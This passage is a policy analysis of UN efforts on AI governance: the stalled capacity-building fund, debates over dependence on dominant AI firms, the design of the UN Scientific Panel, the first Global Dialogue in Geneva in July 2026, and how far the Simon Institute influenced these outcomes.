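States have moved slowly since. In the Compact they had asked only for voluntary financing options, and the United Nations lists that task as completed because the Secretary-General submitted the report. According to UN India, Guterres announced a target of $3 billion in February 2026, which he called less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that in July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon. By then more than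 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on capacity building. The Bridgetown summit ended with a call for more investment and a proposal for shared regional pools of AI chips. None of these announcements put money into the fund. The South Centre's frustration is plain in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), which asks for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress.

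### Whether sharing deepens dependence

A better-funded programme might still leave power just as concentrated. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that spreading AI and reducing the concentration of power are different goals, and that the UN's pursuit of the first undermines the second. A country can build its own data centre and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The Scientific Panel warned in 2026 that countries relying on foreign technology "may gain access to AI while losing practical control" over its standards and safeguards. McNeil objects that the panel nonetheless supports a global fund that may depend on the dominant companies for money, computing power and training.

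The financing report gives McNeil some grounds for concern. For the least prepared countries, it recommends a little local computing power supplemented by cloud services. It also suggests that companies offer services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools", which sounds more like winning customers than giving aid. The report does propose publishing the fund's contributions and decisions and guarding against undue commercial influence. A commentary in Tech Policy Press also says that any new fund must prevent conflicts of interest.

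Governments can also use dependence to coerce other countries. Dennis and colleagues describe how a government could let another country build its public services on a shared model and later threaten to cut off access. The government could also restrict trade in AI technology, then offer to relax the restrictions and present this as benefit sharing.

Wiaterek and Snoeij, the institute's fellow, make a similar criticism in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025). They expect benefit sharing on its current course to strengthen the United States and China. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research but usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products. They suggest finding countries with enough bargaining power to demand better terms, and India is their main candidate because it was OpenAI's second-largest market.

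Stauffer can answer part of this. He counts dependence among his three risks, and power stations, networks and schools keep their value whichever company supplies the model. A UN fund with many donors would also be less likely to tie a country to one patron than a deal with Washington or Beijing. With independent verification, importing countries would learn things about a model that they could not find out alone. But the companies that control chips, data centres and frontier models would still control them. Stauffer proposes to spread the gains from AI and to check its safety, but says much less about who owns it.

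Stauffer's aims conflict most over open models. A downloaded model is the only form of access that a foreign supplier cannot easily withdraw, and local developers can adapt it to their own languages and needs. Stauffer values this, but he thinks that models that could be misused for bioweapons or terrorism should stay closed, and that governments need to be much more precise about which models those are. His caution is well founded, because nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. Yet if the most capable models stay on company servers, the countries using them remain dependent on those companies.

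Binding guarantees of continued access would reduce that problem, and so would giving importing countries a say in which models are too dangerous to release. Dennis and colleagues recommend that benefit-sharing schemes include ways to hold suppliers to their commitments, and that low- and middle-income countries help design the schemes. Those countries could more easily accept Stauffer's case for selective limits if it came with both measures.

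## Participation, advice to diplomats and what states adopted

Low- and middle-income countries can help design benefit-sharing schemes only in a forum that admits them. Stauffer favours the UN because nearly every country already belongs to it. In his interview with the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, he called the UN's work on AI more legitimate and representative than the summits and clubs that richer states had led.

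### The case for the UN

Many governments share this view for defensive reasons. According to *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, they hope that working through the UN will keep them from depending on technology and rules they had no part in developing. National summits have produced many declarations and pledges, but CFR considers their effects uneven and unclear.

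Stauffer also thinks governments increasingly talk only when they already agree, although they most need to talk when trust is low. American and Chinese officials achieved little when they met in Geneva to discuss AI, but he wants such talks to continue. A club of like-minded states is poorly suited to talks between governments that distrust each other, since its members already agree on a good deal.

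He recommends holding meetings in Geneva, which he regards as relatively neutral ground. Most countries already have missions there, and many international organizations they trust are based there. This saves small states money, because diplomats posted to Geneva can attend AI meetings without needing flights or hotels. The institute has an office in the city and would gain from more AI diplomacy there, but the point about cost still holds.

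Stauffer accepts that some progress will come from other formats, including small groups and bilateral deals, and he co-wrote the paper *The Future of the AI Summit Series* with Velasco, Martinet and 27 others.

None of this gives the UN power over the United States or China. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) expects the UN process to be most useful among other countries, by making their technical rules compatible.

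Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, raises a different problem, which is that states with little capacity are choosing among governance models designed by others. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue. Eight days later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body funded by AI companies. Three days after that, China presented a new cooperation organization to the Global South. The United States was already leading Pax Silica, an alliance on chips, computing power and minerals that admits only political partners. Schoemaker accepts that the UN, unlike either bloc, offers a model accountable to all states. But a government with few experts still has to decide whose system to endorse, even if it might have wanted to help build one.

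### Training for diplomats

The Simon Institute's training partly addresses Schoemaker's point, because a diplomat who understands a proposal can try to amend it. In its 2023 submission, the institute argued that the UN system lacked expertise on the technical causes of AI's risks and opportunities.

The briefings for Geneva missions and the courses for New York missions cover AI governance in general. Offering the New York courses in French as well as English makes sense, because many African diplomats work in French. The live demonstrations show delegates what current AI systems can do. These systems change so quickly that a delegate who last tried a chatbot two years ago would have a badly outdated idea of them.

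The institute's Digital Watch profile also mentions briefings on benefit sharing and on compute governance, which means using the chips and data centres behind AI for oversight. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialized chips, and very few companies make them, so governments can track chips and attach conditions to their sale more easily than they can with software. The chips that a safety regime might track are also the ones that a Global South delegate's government wants to buy, and an export rule written for safety reasons could keep it from getting them.

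In January 2023 the institute also held a workshop on using forecasting in the UN's work on its development goals, and that September it ran one with the UN Futures Lab Network on how frontier technologies might develop. The workshops most directly related to decisions were those for negotiators working on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

Advisers choose which options to explain. The institute's largest funders cared about catastrophic risk, and a small mission with no other technical advice would find it hard to notice a slant. Several groups disagree with the institute, and missions could guard against a slant by hearing from them too.

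### Experts, regions and governments

The institute's Blueprints report covers the design of the two new UN bodies. The Digital Watch profile describes the report only as an outline of "structural considerations", so the profile doesn't show which designs the institute preferred.

One choice was how to weigh expertise against regional balance. The March 2025 zero draft of the resolution on the two bodies provided for an expert committee and an advisory committee. According to the International Chamber of Commerce's response (ICC, 2025), the draft divided forty advisory seats equally among the UN's regional groups, with due consideration for expertise, gender and variety of disciplines. Each of the five groups would have had eight seats, so Africa's 54 states would have had as many as Eastern Europe's 23.

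Such a quota can exclude strong candidates from places with many AI researchers. But a panel on AI's effects needs people who know why a crop-disease app fails in Malawi, and a machine learning specialist from California may know very little about that. A panel loses more expertise to regional balance when it has to judge technical claims about frontier models than when its task is broad.

Negotiators also had to decide how much control governments should have. Iran said openly that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", a view that others quietly shared, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*. Oweke reports in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel and have more say over nominations. Their position suggests that greater independence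 would not automatically give the panel more standing in the Global South, because governments that had no part in choosing the experts might see them as another outside authority.

Stauffer's comparison with the IPCC is inconclusive because governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This gives the summaries political weight but also lets governments soften them. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, would have given governments and experts separate roles through a council of member states and a committee of experts.

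### How close companies should come

The institute called it essential to involve companies and universities because they had almost all the technical expertise on AI. It also wanted citizens to have a legitimate say. But some members of the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition that campaigns on behalf of people in the Global South, wanted the UN to exclude "industry-backed stakeholders" from the panel. They also wanted strict rules on conflicts of interest, according to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum’s Submission to the UN Survey*, which summarizes both demands.

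The two positions are closer than they appear, because the Forum's members would still let the panel consult companies independently, and the institute's 2023 text, written before the panel existed, did not ask for companies to have seats on it. A panel could question a developer's engineers about a safety test without letting them vote on the panel's conclusions.

University researchers whose laboratories depend on a company's money or computing power are a harder case. Excluding all of them could remove many of the people who understand frontier models best. The zero draft required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, which would inform readers of a conflict but not remove it.

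### What the resolution settled

The General Assembly adopted the resolution (79/325) in August 2025. States launched both bodies the following month, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). They created a single panel of 40 experts instead of two committees. The Secretary-General recommended the members and the General Assembly appointed them, so governments made the final decision on who joined. Members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution, according to the United Nations.

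This was a compromise between state control and scientific freedom. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has yet to explain how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Without that explanation, they write, it is hard to tell the panel apart from the many interest groups already active in AI governance.

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report by the start of July. The report covers seven areas. It points to more than 40 AI governance frameworks and guidelines, which are inconsistent and have hardly been tested, according to The Next Web (2026). The companies that build AI still run many of the safety assessments, and the panel wants stronger independent evaluation and common standards.

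The panel warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI, as IISD reports. It also found no robust way to evaluate AI agents that act on their own. It covered harms already happening, including AI-generated images of child abuse and the environmental cost of data centres. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, said that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely set the speed and direction of AI, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. ITU also presents the lack of capacity to oversee AI as a divide between countries, which is close to Stauffer's argument about dependence.

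### Safety and the AI divide in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. More than 1,000 organizations from outside government also took part. The ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, a Global South country, chaired the meeting. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that Guterres said at the opening that every country now had "a seat at the table".

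Safety and the AI divide had equal standing on the programme. They were two of its four themes, and each theme had its own plenary, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The safety session lasted almost three hours, judging by the recording for the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, and the UN's disaster risk office helped run it. The institute had worked with that office on AI as a disaster risk three years earlier.

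The balance looks different in the co-chairs' summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI can help development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, skills, data and institutions still shape who can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
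- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

One of the four areas is devoted to the AI divide, which also comes up in the first. None is devoted to safety or mentions loss of control. The clearest safety concern in them is harm to children, on which Guterres had also called for a pledge. Companies that took the pledge would test any system a child can reach, keep it from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human.

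The list records only points of agreement and could omit a subject that delegates debated at length, so it doesn't show that they ignored frontier safety. But a diplomat who uses the summary to set priorities for the next meeting will find a much stronger mandate for capacity building than for controlling frontier AI.

The Global Digital Justice Forum, whose main concern is justice for the Global South, made some of the strongest demands on safety. In its submission *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), it wrote that voluntary safety commitments had failed. It wanted compulsory risk assessments before companies release high-risk systems, and audits afterwards. It also wanted public money for a network of AI research centres in the Global South, because private investors avoid risky projects with low returns.

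The Forum's central principle was "common but differentiated responsibilities", borrowed from environmental law. All countries share a duty, but those that did more to cause a problem, or have more means to solve it, must do more. For AI, the countries with frontier developers would carry the heaviest obligations. That would fit Stauffer's distinction between frontier safety and the local use of AI, and answer the fear that safety rules will hold poorer countries back. The four areas of convergence do not include the principle, and the United States and China would have an obvious reason to resist it.

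### Whether the institute made a difference

Several UN decisions agree with what the institute has publicly supported, though its more demanding proposals have made little progress.

| The institute's position | What happened at the UN | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Govern AI through a body open to all states | The Global Dialogue, with 163 countries at its first meeting | Close |
| Regular scientific reports on AI and its effects | The Scientific Panel and its preliminary report | Close |
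| Draw on company expertise | Companies joined the Dialogue; panel members serve independently of them | Partial |
| Compatible incident reports and safety standards | Costa Rica suggested a basic version by 2027 | Proposal only |
| Worldwide verification of developers' safety measures | Neither new body can inspect developers or make rules | None |

The order of events is evidence against crediting the institute with the idea for the two bodies. AEI notes that the UN AI Advisory Body recommended both. According to SebastianSchmidt's summary, the first draft of the Global Digital Compact already included new institutions when the institute responded to it. In its 2023 submission, the institute already took a UN board of AI experts for granted. When Stauffer praised the Scientific Panel in his interview, states had already agreed to create it.

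The institute could still have influenced the details. Good evidence of this would be a phrase that appeared in its advice before it appeared in a draft, or a negotiator's statement that a workshop had changed a delegation's position, but the Digital Watch profile contains neither.

The way states negotiated makes the institute's influence harder to judge. Tech Policy Press reports that they invited outside groups to take part only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time, so the institute had little chance to sway them in open meetings. Its private advice and workshops may therefore have mattered more, but they left almost no public record. Other groups' influence is also hard to trace. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a Geneva event in July 2026 agreed that UN processes on AI do not show how outside contributions shape the results.

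Similar ideas also circulate among a fairly small group of people. Bengio, for example, co-wrote the paper on AI summits with Stauffer before co-chairing the panel. Costa Rica's suggestion included compatible incident reporting, which the institute had recommended in 2023, but the AI Governance for Humanity Lab made a similar recommendation. A delegate could have got the idea from either group, or from a colleague at home who had never heard of the institute.

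New co-chairs are preparing the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges them to use the panel's findings to plan it. If the institute published its advice to delegations before that meeting, outsiders could compare the advice with what the co-chairs and governments then did.
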